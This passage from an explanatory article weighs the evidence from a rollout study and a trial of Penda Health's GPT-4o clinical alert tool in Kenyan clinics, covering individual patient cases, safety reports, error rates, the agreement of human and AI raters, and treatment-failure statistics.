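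In other cases, the clinician had the important information but had not acted on it. The 2024 audit by Agweyu and colleagues describes a 25-year-old woman whose only diagnosis was acute rhinitis, an inflamed nose, although her blood test showed anemia with unusually small red cells. GPT-4o pointed this out and suggested iron deficiency as a likely cause, and the clinician added it to the final notes.

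OpenAI published a fuller record of a similar case from AI Consult 2. The clinician had diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. The patient's hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was low at 9.9 grams per deciliter. The red cells were also small, averaging 58.3 femtoliters, compared with at least 80 in most healthy adults. GPT-4o responded that the diagnosis did not account for the anemia, and recommended looking for the cause and including it in the treatment plan. The clinician then added a diagnosis of iron deficiency anemia.

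That was an improvement, but the clinician's final record gave iron deficiency as the diagnosis with no new test. GPT-4o had named it as one possible cause and suggested testing for it. Iron deficiency is a common cause of small red cells, but this patient also had a high red cell count for someone with anemia. That combination is more typical of thalassemia, an inherited condition that iron does not treat.

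The final record still listed bacterial tonsillitis, although the test for strep, the most common bacterial cause, was negative. GPT-4o's response did not question that diagnosis. Another bacterium could have been responsible, but a virus is at least as likely, so the alert may have corrected one diagnosis but left a doubtful one in place. The published record leaves out the treatment, so it does not show whether the patient received iron or an unnecessary antibiotic.

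A child's case in the 2024 audit is better evidence that care changed, and not only the record. The child came in with a cough and abdominal pain, and the first notes contained no bowel diagnosis. GPT-4o pointed out long-standing soiling and suggested constipation as the cause. The clinician examined the child and diagnosed encopresis, the leakage of stool that usually results from chronic constipation. The treatment plan included laxatives, advice on diet and a toilet routine.

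Most changes in the audit were smaller. For example, a clinician correctly diagnosed a two-year-old's cold, and GPT-4o's advice led only to a more suitable dose of cetirizine, an allergy medicine.

The audit's reviewers credited GPT-4o with a change only if the change matched something specific in its response and differed from the first notes. This rule is sensible, but the clinician who treated the woman with rhinitis might have been about to add the anemia anyway.

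### Bad advice, followed and refused

In another case from the audit, a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed antibiotics inappropriately. In the rollout study, by contrast, a red alert led a clinician to stop metronidazole for a toddler with diarrhea. Two cases are too few to tell whether the tool causes more unnecessary prescriptions than it prevents, so researchers have to compare prescriptions across thousands of visits.

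Penda's follow-up of the audit cases could have missed the harm from unnecessary antibiotics, which cost patients money and help resistant bacteria spread to other people.

In another case, GPT-4o gave potentially unsafe advice, but the clinician overrode it, reached the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. In a third, GPT-4o's advice reflected the wording of its instructions instead of the patient's needs, which Agweyu and colleagues call prompt overfitting. Penda risks this whenever it fixes a problem by adding to a prompt, because a line that helps with one type of patient can produce irrelevant advice for another.

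Some of the model's most worrying responses left something out. For a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, GPT-4o did not recommend a pregnancy test, even though a pregnancy outside the womb can cause such pain and can be fatal. For a five-year-old with a month of snoring and a runny nose, it concentrated on sinusitis and did not consider enlarged adenoids (tissue behind the nose). That omission was much less dangerous, and the reviewers rated it as a partial gap in reasoning, not a major one.

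### Twelve patient safety reports

Penda has had a system for patient safety reports since 2020, and any staff member can file one. Customer service staff often file them after learning that a patient was harmed or could have been. The reports include near misses and harm that nobody could have prevented, such as a reaction to a medicine in a patient with no known allergy. Penda's clinical quality team reviews all of them.

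Staff filed 12 reports during the rollout study, five about patients whose clinicians did not have the tool and seven about patients whose clinicians did. For each report, reviewers considered whether there had been a lapse in care, how serious the event was, and whether AI Consult had contributed to harm or could have reduced it. Shadow mode had stored the alerts hidden from clinicians without the tool, so reviewers could read them. The table groups the reports by the conclusions Korom and colleagues describe.

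| Reviewers' conclusion | Clinician without the tool | Clinician with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o gave a warning that might have prevented or reduced harm | 3: anemia that nobody investigated, an unsafe prescription for a newborn, and high-risk chest pain (the patient died) | 3, including an infant who died |
| GPT-4o missed the problem | 0 | 3: a misdiagnosis involving a child's peptic ulcer, an unsafe drug in early pregnancy, and a missed positive test for *H. pylori* |
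| The notes lacked the necessary detail, or the patient left before care was complete | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

There were seven reports in the group with the tool and five in the group without it. If the tool made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three-quarters of the time, so the two extra reports are not evidence that the tool was dangerous.

Korom and colleagues conclude that in half of the reports, clinicians might have prevented harm by using AI Consult and following its guidance. That share is best read as an upper limit, because clinicians in the trial fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. The reviewers also knew that something had gone wrong, which can make a warning seem more obvious than it would have been during a busy shift.

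Red alerts were also common. Nearly half of all visits without the tool started with at least one, so two or three of the five patients in that group would probably have had one by coincidence. The content of the alerts is therefore more informative than their color. In the three cases in the table, the hidden alerts concerned the problem the clinician had missed, which is much harder to attribute to coincidence.

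### The two deaths

The patient with chest pain was a young adult with a fast heart rate. GPT-4o returned several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The clinician was in the comparison group, so the software stored the alerts without showing them, and the patient died.

Korom and colleagues judged this death potentially preventable. They do not give its cause or how soon after the visit it happened, so the patient's chances of survival with different care would have been hard to estimate. The alerts could have led to an earlier referral, but a hospital would still have had to find the problem and treat it in time.

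Penda reviewed cases after an adverse event, which was too late for this patient. More than 100 visits a day in the comparison group started with a hidden red alert, so staff could hardly have checked each one as it arrived. But Penda could have shown every clinician the alerts for a few especially dangerous combinations, such as chest pain with abnormal vital signs. This would have made the two groups slightly more alike and the study slightly less informative.

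Nobody knew at the time whether AI Consult helped patients. That uncertainty is the usual reason for giving a new tool to only half of the clinicians in a study, but it is a weaker reason for hiding a specific warning that a patient may be in immediate danger.

The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. GPT-4o returned several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the infant's breathing and give oxygen. The infant died. The visit took place early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it is not known whether this clinician saw the alerts.

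This uncertainty matters because missing alerts would require a software repair, while dismissed alerts would require better training at Penda. Both problems existed that month. According to OpenAI, clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not yet know how important the alerts were. Korom and colleagues write that clinicians with the tool ignored critical alerts in some of the 12 cases, but their account of the infant's visit does not establish that this was one of them.

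In both deaths, as in the case of the boy with the heart defect, an important clue was a vital sign that someone had already recorded. A fixed rule can flag low oxygen or a very fast pulse, so a clinic without a language model could get some of the same protection from basic alarms if its clinicians saw and acted on them.

### What the tool missed

In the three cases where GPT-4o missed the problem, the visit went ahead as it would have without the tool. One of the missed test results was for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause stomach ulcers.

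The unsafe prescription in early pregnancy is the most troubling of the three, because pregnancy changes which drugs are safe and Penda's software sends recorded pregnancies to the model. Korom and colleagues do not say whether the record included this pregnancy. If it did, GPT-4o received that information and still gave no adequate warning. If it did not, the fault lay in the notes or in a missing pregnancy test. Clinicians look to the tool for help with pregnant patients. In the 2024 interviews, a nurse told Obong'o and colleagues that staff used the button version mostly in antenatal care, and a clinician in the rollout survey asked Penda to add current guidelines for pregnant women.

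Fixed rules would suit two of these problems well. Software can compare each prescription with a list of drugs unsafe in early pregnancy and flag a positive test that has no matching diagnosis or treatment. Penda could run such checks alongside GPT-4o.

Korom and colleagues emphasize that none of AI Consult's suggestions created a new risk in the 12 reports. This is reassuring about the cases that staff reported, but a missing warning can also contribute to harm if a clinician takes a green check mark as approval. The published summaries do not give the colors AI Consult showed in the three cases that GPT-4o missed.

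The reports also capture very few clinic mistakes, since physicians found treatment errors in about a third of even the visits with a green treatment check. Most of those errors probably did no noticeable harm, but some patients may have been harmed without telling Penda. Nicholas Okumu, an orthopedic surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital who did not work on the trial, told NPR that approved AI can still cause harm and needs active oversight. The reports can provide only part of that oversight because they depend on staff hearing about problems.

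Even if the reports had captured every case in which the tool's advice harmed a patient, they could not rule out rare harm. If bad advice harmed one patient in every 7,000 visits, there would still be about a 5% chance that the study's 20,589 visits with the tool included no cases. At that rate, bad advice would harm nearly 60 patients a year across Penda's roughly 400,000 annual visits. Reviewers in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues attributed none of its six deaths to the tool, but with fewer than 5,000 patients in the AI group, the trial provided even less evidence about rare harms.

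## Effects on diagnoses, treatment plans and prescriptions

In both the rollout study and the trial, physicians graded visit records, and clinicians with the tool got better grades. The trial also measured particular decisions, such as whether a patient with a fever got the right antibiotic, and these hardly differed between clinicians with and without the tool.

### Error rates in the rollout study

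The table shows the reductions in errors that Korom and colleagues found during the seven weeks of coaching. The last column covers the month before coaching. The error rates are approximate and are derived from the published reductions.

| Error in | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) |
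| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 6.4% (-5.6% to 17.1%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 4.3% (-3.0% to 11.1%) |

The researchers calculated these results as if every visit were independent. When they adjusted for similarities between visits to the same clinician, and for differences in clinic, age, sex and insurance, the reductions for diagnosis (17%) and treatment (12%) barely changed. The reduction for history fell to 25%. The reduction for investigations stayed at about 10% but was no longer statistically significant.

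The results can also be given as the number needed to treat, which here means the number of visits with the tool for each error avoided. Physicians found an unsuitable medicine in 59.4% of visits without the tool and 52.3% with it. The difference is 7.1 visits in every 100, so the tool prevented one such error in about every 14 visits. The published figures for the broader categories are 11 for history, 28 for investigations, 18 for diagnosis and 14 for treatment. All these figures measure errors, including minor ones, not how many patients recovered because of the tool.

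Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. They calculated this by dividing Penda's 400,000 annual visits by the numbers needed to treat. But 400,000 is roughly the total for all visits, and more than a third of those were of types the study excluded, such as requests for a lab test. Without them, the estimates fall to about 14,000 and 18,000.

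Physicians also marked specific faults in each record. Missing physical examination findings fell the most, from 45% of visits to 34%, followed by missing history details, from 69% to 59%. Missing advice or follow-up plans fell from 63% to 55%. The share of visits with a main diagnosis that was probably wrong fell from 26.5% to 23.2%.

Some faults did not become rarer. Physicians found an important second diagnosis missing in 27% of visits in both groups, even though Penda's prompt was strict about missed second conditions such as anemia. The physicians' rating form overlapped with Penda's prompt, which could have favored the tool, but the overlap gave it no visible advantage on this item.

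The improvement in investigations may partly reflect more testing. Physicians found an important test missing in 33% of visits with the tool and 37% without it, but they found an unjustified test in 16% of visits with the tool and 14% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, the main scale did not count needless tests as errors, so a clinician could score better simply by ordering more tests.

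### Weaker effects before coaching

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Many alerts arrived late or did not appear, and Penda was still adjusting the prompts, so we would expect a weak effect if the alerts themselves improve care.

It is uncertain how much the effect grew after that. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, an increase as large as the one for diagnosis would appear by chance about 18% of the time if the tool's true effect had stayed the same. For history-taking, the chance is about 4%. For investigations, the effect shrank slightly. The clearest growth was therefore in history-taking, the part of the visit that depends most on what the clinician writes down, during weeks when Penda was pressing clinicians to document as they went along.

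Visits with red responses are better evidence that the alerts mattered. Korom and colleagues compared only visits in which GPT-4o returned at least one red response for the category in question, including responses that shadow mode hid from the clinician. In these visits, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer diagnostic errors and 18% fewer treatment errors. Coaching alone would not obviously produce a larger effect in visits where the tool interrupts. However, the intervals around these estimates are wide, and clinicians with the tool set off fewer red responses on their first attempt, so the two groups' red visits may not have been equally difficult.

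The effect was not clearly larger or smaller in visits that physicians rated as more urgent. There were too few urgent visits to be sure, and the results for both diagnosis and treatment in those visits are compatible with no effect.

### Physicians and AI models as raters

The physicians who graded the rollout visits often disagreed about what counted as an error. Researchers measure such agreement with a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

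kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.22 for treatment. Physicians found errors in about half of treatment plans, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.22 puts the physicians' agreement 22% of the way from 50% to 100%, or at about 61%. Kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis, 0.26 for history and 0.29 for investigations. Statisticians call agreement in this range "fair." The physicians had training, examples of every score and regular office hours for questions, so better preparation might not have helped much.

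Random disagreement among the physicians tends to shrink the measured difference between two groups, so the tool's effect on what they were rating may be larger than the ratings suggest. But averaging over many raters does not remove a bias they share, such as a tendency to give a well-written note the benefit of the doubt.

Korom and colleagues also gave the same rating task to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models' ratings generally showed larger effects than the physicians' ratings did.

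| Relative reduction in errors | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

In most comparisons, the models agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. On treatment errors, kappa was 0.35 between GPT-4.1 and a physician, compared with 0.22 between two physicians. This does not make GPT-4.1 the better judge, because two inconsistent raters often disagree with each other, and each tends to agree more with a third rater who applies the same standard every time, even if that standard is slightly wrong.

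The way the notes were graded may have inflated the larger effects, as the researchers acknowledge. Clinicians with AI Consult revised their notes until an OpenAI model no longer flagged problems, and two other OpenAI models then graded those notes. If the models apply similar criteria, the grades would rise faster than the quality of care. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

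GPT-4.1's result for treatment also depends on the statistical method. In one model that accounts for similarities between visits to the same clinician, the reduction falls from 21.5% to 12.8%, close to the physicians' figure, but in another it stays at 20%. For history, both methods give reductions of about 40%, well above the physicians' estimate. The extra effect that the AI raters found is therefore best supported for note-taking, where Goodhart's law is also the biggest concern.

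### The trial's ratings of 2,000 visits

In the trial, Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records and rated how far they agreed that the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate and the notes were comprehensive. Agweyu and colleagues report adjusted odds ratios favoring the tool of 1.74 for diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 for treatment (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 for the notes (1.24 to 2.27). All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

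An odds ratio of 1.74 means that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis are 74% higher with the tool, but the number of appropriate diagnoses rises by less than 74%. Suppose that 80% of diagnoses are appropriate without the tool. The odds are then 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by 1.74 gives odds of 6.96, which means that about 87% of diagnoses are appropriate with the tool. That is only 9% more appropriate diagnoses, because most were already appropriate. The table repeats the calculation for other hypothetical starting points.

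| Appropriate diagnoses without the tool | With the tool, if the odds ratio is 1.74 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 27% |
| 70% | 80% | 15% |
| 80% | 87% | 9% |
| 90% | 94% | 4% |

The trial's odds ratios also cover the whole five-point scale rather than a single cutoff between good and bad. They are based on the assumption that the tool raised the odds of a better rating by the same factor at every step, whether from "disagree" to "neutral" or from "agree" to "strongly agree." Some of the improvement could therefore come from good records that became slightly better.

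The rollout study's results for diagnosis and treatment both convert to odds ratios of about 1.3. Surprisingly, the trial found a larger effect without extra coaching. One possible reason is that its six raters were more consistent than the rollout's 108, so noise obscured less of the difference. The software had also improved by then, which may have contributed. Alternatively, the true effects may have been similar, since the trial's intervals extend down to about 1.25.

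The three odds ratios in the trial are also suspiciously similar, whereas in the rollout study the tool had twice as large an effect on history as on diagnosis. If a clear, full note gives the reader a good impression of the clinician, that impression may raise the grades for diagnosis and treatment too, which is known as a halo effect. The tool may also have helped equally with all three, and the odds ratios alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

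### Do better records mean better care?

The physicians who graded the trial's visits saw only the notes. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into those notes, so a plan could look better without any change in what the patient was told. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release the tool's responses and the individual ratings within a year of publication. Comparing the responses with the final notes would show how much of the improvement came from copied text.

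The study by Abaluck and colleagues at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, comes closest to a direct test. Health workers with a three-year diploma wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician examined the same patient independently and later judged both versions without being told which was which. Academic physicians also judged 59 of the cases from written records alone.

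The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans for 59 patients, and the revisions lowered that by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined those patients saw a fall of only 4 points, which could be chance. Across all 450 patients whose plans they rated, the examining physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that by 1 point. Revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine, but they contained more tests that the physicians considered useless.

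This is a reason to be cautious about grading care from notes, but the evidence is limited. The researchers chose the 59 cases because their ratings were serious or had changed, and by a rough calculation, the gap between the two groups of physicians would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The academics may also have been right. Much of the gap seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and a physician focused on today's complaint may give too little weight to the risk of a stroke ten years from now.

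After reading the model's comments, the Nigerian health workers ordered anemia tests for 14.5% of patients, up from 9.1%. But they still missed about nine in ten of the patients whose laboratory results showed anemia, the same as before. Nearly all the extra tests went to people without anemia.

The Nigerian results show that a language model can make records look considerably better while physicians who know the patients see little change. They do not prove that Penda's ratings are inflated, because Penda's clinical officers have different training and AI Consult checks a visit at five points instead of commenting once on a finished plan.

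Some of what the raters saw at Penda was the care patients received. A prescription is an instruction to the pharmacy, so deleting a drug from the plan normally changes what the patient takes. In one rollout case, a clinician had prescribed a tablet combining a steroid with a sedating antihistamine to a 26-year-old with a cold. After a red alert, the clinician replaced it with a non-sedating antihistamine and nose drops. In another case, a clinician had ordered only a urine test for a woman with itching and discharge, and a yellow alert led the clinician to add a vaginal swab.

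The fall in unsuitable medicines, from 59.4% to 52.3% of visits, is therefore the rollout study's best evidence that patients were treated differently. Even this figure depends partly on the notes, because the treatment scale gave the lowest score to any antibiotic with no reason for it in the documented findings. An antibiotic for a sore throat could be judged acceptable if the clinician recorded pus on the tonsils, but would count as a serious error if the note gave no such reason.

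### Antibiotics, blood pressure and other specific measures

The trial's counts of particular decisions are less open to this problem. In March 2025, before the trial began, PATH named high blood pressure, diabetes, malnutrition in young children and antibiotic prescribing as areas of interest, so nobody could have picked them afterwards to suit the results. PATH chose them because these conditions are common but often go untreated or misdiagnosed. The table gives the counts from Agweyu and colleagues.

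| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic decision, fever of at least 38°C | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Antimalarial given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of hypertension in adults | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
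| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under five | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Child referred to a nutritionist | 35 of 120 (29%) | 44 of 130 (34%) | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |
| Adult classified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |
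| At-risk adult tested for diabetes | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 0.84 (0.56 to 1.26) |
| Treatment started after a diabetes diagnosis | 25 of 33 (76%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | 0.80 (0.01 to 59.3) |

Officers prescribed antibiotics to 79% of feverish patients without the tool (135 of 170) and 76% with it (110 of 145). In both groups, they made the correct decision, either choosing the right drug or giving none, less than half the time. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for the tool to change, or that there were too few feverish patients to show an effect.

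The second explanation is hard to dismiss. If 46% of decisions are correct without the tool, the confidence interval puts the share with it between 29% and 57%. In the rollout study, which covered all kinds of visits, physicians saw probable misuse of antibiotics in 24.7% of visits without the tool and 21.9% with it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With 315 feverish patients, the trial could easily have missed an improvement of that size. Across all patients in the trial, spending on antibiotics was slightly lower with the tool.

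The hypertension result is more informative because it covers nearly 5,600 adults. Officers with the tool made slightly fewer new diagnoses, even though hypertension seems easy to check for automatically, since blood pressure is already in the record. The top of the confidence interval corresponds to only about four extra diagnoses per 1,000 adults, so AI Consult is unlikely to have uncovered many overlooked cases. Fewer diagnoses are not necessarily worse, because pain or anxiety can raise a single reading, and the counts do not show how many patients truly had hypertension.

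Several of the other comparisons are too small to be useful. Only 59 patients received antimalarials, and the interval for misuse runs from a large reduction to a more than threefold increase in the odds. The interval for diabetes treatment, 0.01 to 59.3, is so wide that it is practically uninformative. The results for malnutrition and for starting blood pressure treatment could be consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or a similar harm.

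### The diabetes result

The only statistically significant difference in the table is that fewer adults were classified as at risk of type 2 diabetes when officers had the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest this may be good news. In their account, GPT-4o identified some of these patients as already having diabetes, which moved them from "at risk" to "known diabetes" and spared them needless screening.

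The published counts give this explanation little support. If officers with the tool had classified patients as at risk at the same rate as the others, about 135 more adults would have been in the at-risk group. If the tool had moved those 135 people into the diabetes category, the group with the tool should have far more diabetes diagnoses than the trial reports, which is 32 patients, compared with 33 in the group without it. The explanation could still be right if the 32 are only new diagnoses and the trial counted established cases elsewhere, but the paper gives no such count.

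Chance is a simpler possible explanation. The researchers made nine comparisons in this part of the trial and did not adjust for multiple comparisons. If the tool had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this extreme. It would also be premature to conclude that the tool made officers worse at spotting diabetes risk.

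About 94% of at-risk adults in both groups went untested. That matters more to patients than the difference in classification, whatever its cause, because a better classification would have changed little unless officers acted on it.

### Why the ratings and the counts differ

The ratings and the specific measures only partly overlap. Most patients in the trial had infections or other short-term complaints, and an officer can handle a cough better without diagnosing hypertension more often. In the rollout study, a diagnosis that left out clearly high blood pressure could score three out of five, so this omission did not count as an error.

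That explanation works less well for antibiotics, which are central to treating infections. The upper end of the interval for correct antibiotic decisions is 1.55, below the trial's odds ratio of 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan. The two ratios come from different scales and their intervals overlap, so they do not directly contradict each other. But if treatment improved as much as the ratings suggest, feverish patients should have been among the first to show it.

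## What happened to the patients

Few patients in either group had a treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues counted 102 failures among the 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 among the 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08 and a P value of 0.13. The P value means that if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if this figure is below 5%.

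Slightly more patients had a failure with the tool than without it, but the adjusted odds ratio was below 1, which favors the tool. The odds of failure were 102 to 4,591 (0.0222) with the tool and 94 to 4,560 (0.0206) without it, for an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08. The adjustment therefore turned 8% higher odds of failure into 23% lower odds.

### How adjustment can reverse a result

The reversal most likely comes from the uneven spread of the two groups across the clinics. At Zimmerman, which treated more of the trial's patients than any other clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely than others to have a treatment failure regardless of who treated them, that would have raised the AI group's overall failure rate more than the other group's.

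This can reverse a result. In an invented example, Clinic A has sicker patients than Clinic B, and the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at both.

| Invented example | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 0.74 |
| Clinic B (healthier patients) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 0.75 |
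| Both clinics added together | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 1.05 |

In this example, the tool helps at each clinic but looks slightly harmful when the clinics are pooled, because three-quarters of the patients in the tool group came from the clinic with the sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients with others at the same clinic and then combining the comparisons corrects for this and gives an odds ratio of about 0.74.

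Individual officers can distort the totals too, since the average officer had only about two failures. If one officer with the tool had 15 failures among 300 patients, removing that officer would leave the AI group with 87 failures among 4,393 patients, or 1.98%, just below the rate in the other group. A raw count gives every patient the same weight, so a few busy officers with poor or unlucky results can decide which group looks better. The trial's model limits this by allowing for differences between officers.

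### Clinics or officers?

The trial's main model adjusts only for clinic and officer, so the reversal must come from one or both of these adjustments. The main text does not give failure counts by clinic or officer, so readers cannot tell which adjustment mattered more.

Large enough differences between the clinics could explain the reversal even if the officers didn't differ. At eight of the 16 clinics, most of the trial's patients saw an officer with the tool. These eight clinics treated 70% of the AI group but only 32% of the control group. By a rough calculation, the odds ratio would fall from 1.08 to 1 if their underlying failure rate were about 1.2 times the rate at the other eight. For it to fall to 0.77, their rate would have to be about 2.6 times as high.

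Differences of the smaller size are plausible. In the rollout study, Korom and colleagues found that the errors physicians identified varied notably between clinics, although errors in the records are not the same as treatment failures. A 2.6-fold gap between two large sets of clinics in the same chain is less plausible, so differences between officers probably explain part of the reversal.

The patients' characteristics are unlikely to explain the difference, because the groups were very similar in age, sex and type of illness. When Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for these factors, along with the time of the visit and the officer's experience, the odds ratio fell slightly further, to 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.03, P = 0.07).

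The adjusted result is a better estimate than the raw counts because it accounts for the clear imbalance between clinics. Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for clinic and officer in their other main comparisons, so they do not seem to have chosen the method to improve this result. Still, the direction of the effect depends on the model, which estimates differences among 103 officers and 16 clinics from only 196 failures. The raw odds ratio is also uncertain, with an interval of about 0.81 to 1.43 even before allowing for similarities between patients of the same officer. The counts of 102 and 94 are therefore poor evidence that the tool does harm, and the adjusted result of 0.77 is only weak evidence that it helps.

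Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release data that include patients' outcomes, so other statisticians will be able to check whether the result holds under different models, or when they leave out one officer or one clinic at a time.

### Fourteen of sixteen clinics

Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the tool's effect separately for each clinic, and the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16. That would be strong support for the tool if the 16 results were independent, since 16 coin tosses give 14 or more heads only about twice in 1,000 attempts.

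The results from the 14 clinics are not independent. The average clinic had about 12 failures, far too few for a useful estimate, so the researchers used a model that pulls each clinic's result toward the average across all clinics. This is a sensible way to handle small numbers, but the average odds ratio in this model was 0.76 (95% interval 0.50 to 1.12), and pulling individual results toward 0.76 will put most of them below 1. The 14 clinics therefore add little to the overall estimate.

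The same model estimates how much the tool's effect varied between clinics. Agweyu and colleagues call the variation low, and their best estimate implies true odds ratios between about 0.5 and 1.2 at most clinics. The data are also compatible with almost no variation, or with so much that the tool helped patients greatly at some clinics and seriously harmed them at others.

The researchers also did not find that the effect differed between children and adults, day and night, or weekdays and weekends. It was similar for patients with and without the conditions the researchers had singled out, such as high blood pressure. Some of these groups were very small. Only 356 patients came at night, and at the trial's overall rate about seven of them would have had a treatment failure. The tool might be more useful at night, when an officer probably has fewer colleagues to ask, but seven failures are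 too few to show whether it is.

### NPR's "23% decrease"

NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures such as death or unresolved symptoms" and added that the decrease was not statistically significant. The 23% is 1 minus the odds ratio of 0.77. Eight more patients had treatment failures with the tool than without it, though a reader of NPR's sentence would naturally assume there were fewer.

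The 23% reduction is relative to an estimate of how many failures the AI group would have had if their officers had worked without the tool. If the odds ratio of 0.77 is right, that number is about 132, compared with the 102 failures that occurred. The group's risk without the tool would then have been about 2.8%, compared with 2.0% in the control group, which is possible for the reasons above.

The 23% figure covers all kinds of treatment failure combined, although NPR's wording could also suggest that deaths fell by 23%. The trial had only six deaths. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

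The abstract's conclusion that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" errs in the other direction. The trial did not demonstrate a reduction, but the confidence interval extends down to 0.55, which is consistent with a substantial one.

### Five fewer failures per 1,000 patients

Agweyu and colleagues also used their model to predict the average risk of failure with and without the tool. The estimated difference was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a 95% credible interval from 13 fewer to one more. This means there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range, provided that the model and its starting assumptions are right.

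If the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, officers would have to see 200 patients with it to prevent one failure. At the favorable end of the interval, they would have to see 77. At the unfavorable end, the tool would cause one extra failure in every 1,000 patients.

This estimate has the same weakness as the odds ratio because it also comes from a model that adjusts for clinic and officer. In the raw counts, the difference is about 1.5 per 1,000 in the opposite direction.

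At least 165 of the 196 failures involved neither a hospital stay nor a death, since only 31 patients in the analysis went into hospital or died. Agweyu and colleagues do not break the failures down by type, but many were presumably return visits by patients whose symptoms had not cleared up. A return visit is a burden for a patient who has to pay again and miss more work, but it is much less serious than a death.

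### Hospital admissions and deaths

Fourteen patients in the AI group (0.3%) and 17 in the control group (0.4%) went into hospital or died within 14 days. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but with a far wider interval, from 0.30 to 1.94. Agweyu and colleagues decided on this comparison after the trial and describe it as exploratory.

Agweyu and colleagues report 33 serious adverse events across the 16 clinics: 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Their comparison between the groups covers 31 patients. They do not explain the difference, but one patient can have two events, such as an admission followed by a death, and some events may have happened to patients left out of the main analysis. They do not give the number of deaths in each group in the main text.

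Hospital admissions are also an ambiguous measure of a tool like this one, because better diagnosis can increase them. An officer who recognizes severe pneumonia may send a child to hospital who would otherwise have recovered without being admitted. Before the trial, PATH planned to examine whether the tool changed officers' decisions to refer patients for more advanced care, which would help to interpret the admissions, but the main paper reports referrals only for malnourished children.

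Reviewers concluded that the tool had not caused any of the serious events, and Agweyu and colleagues write in the abstract that it "was safe." Co-author Alastair Denniston went further in an announcement from the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, saying that the study shows AI can be "integrated safely into real clinical workflows." Agweyu and colleagues are more careful in the paper's discussion section, where they warn that the lack of a difference between the groups is not evidence that care with the tool is equally safe.

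About 3.7 in every 1,000 control patients were hospitalized or died. At that rate, the confidence interval allows for between roughly three fewer and three more such patients per 1,000 with the tool. An extra three per 1,000 would be a serious harm in a chain with hundreds of thousands of visits a year, and this trial could easily have missed it.

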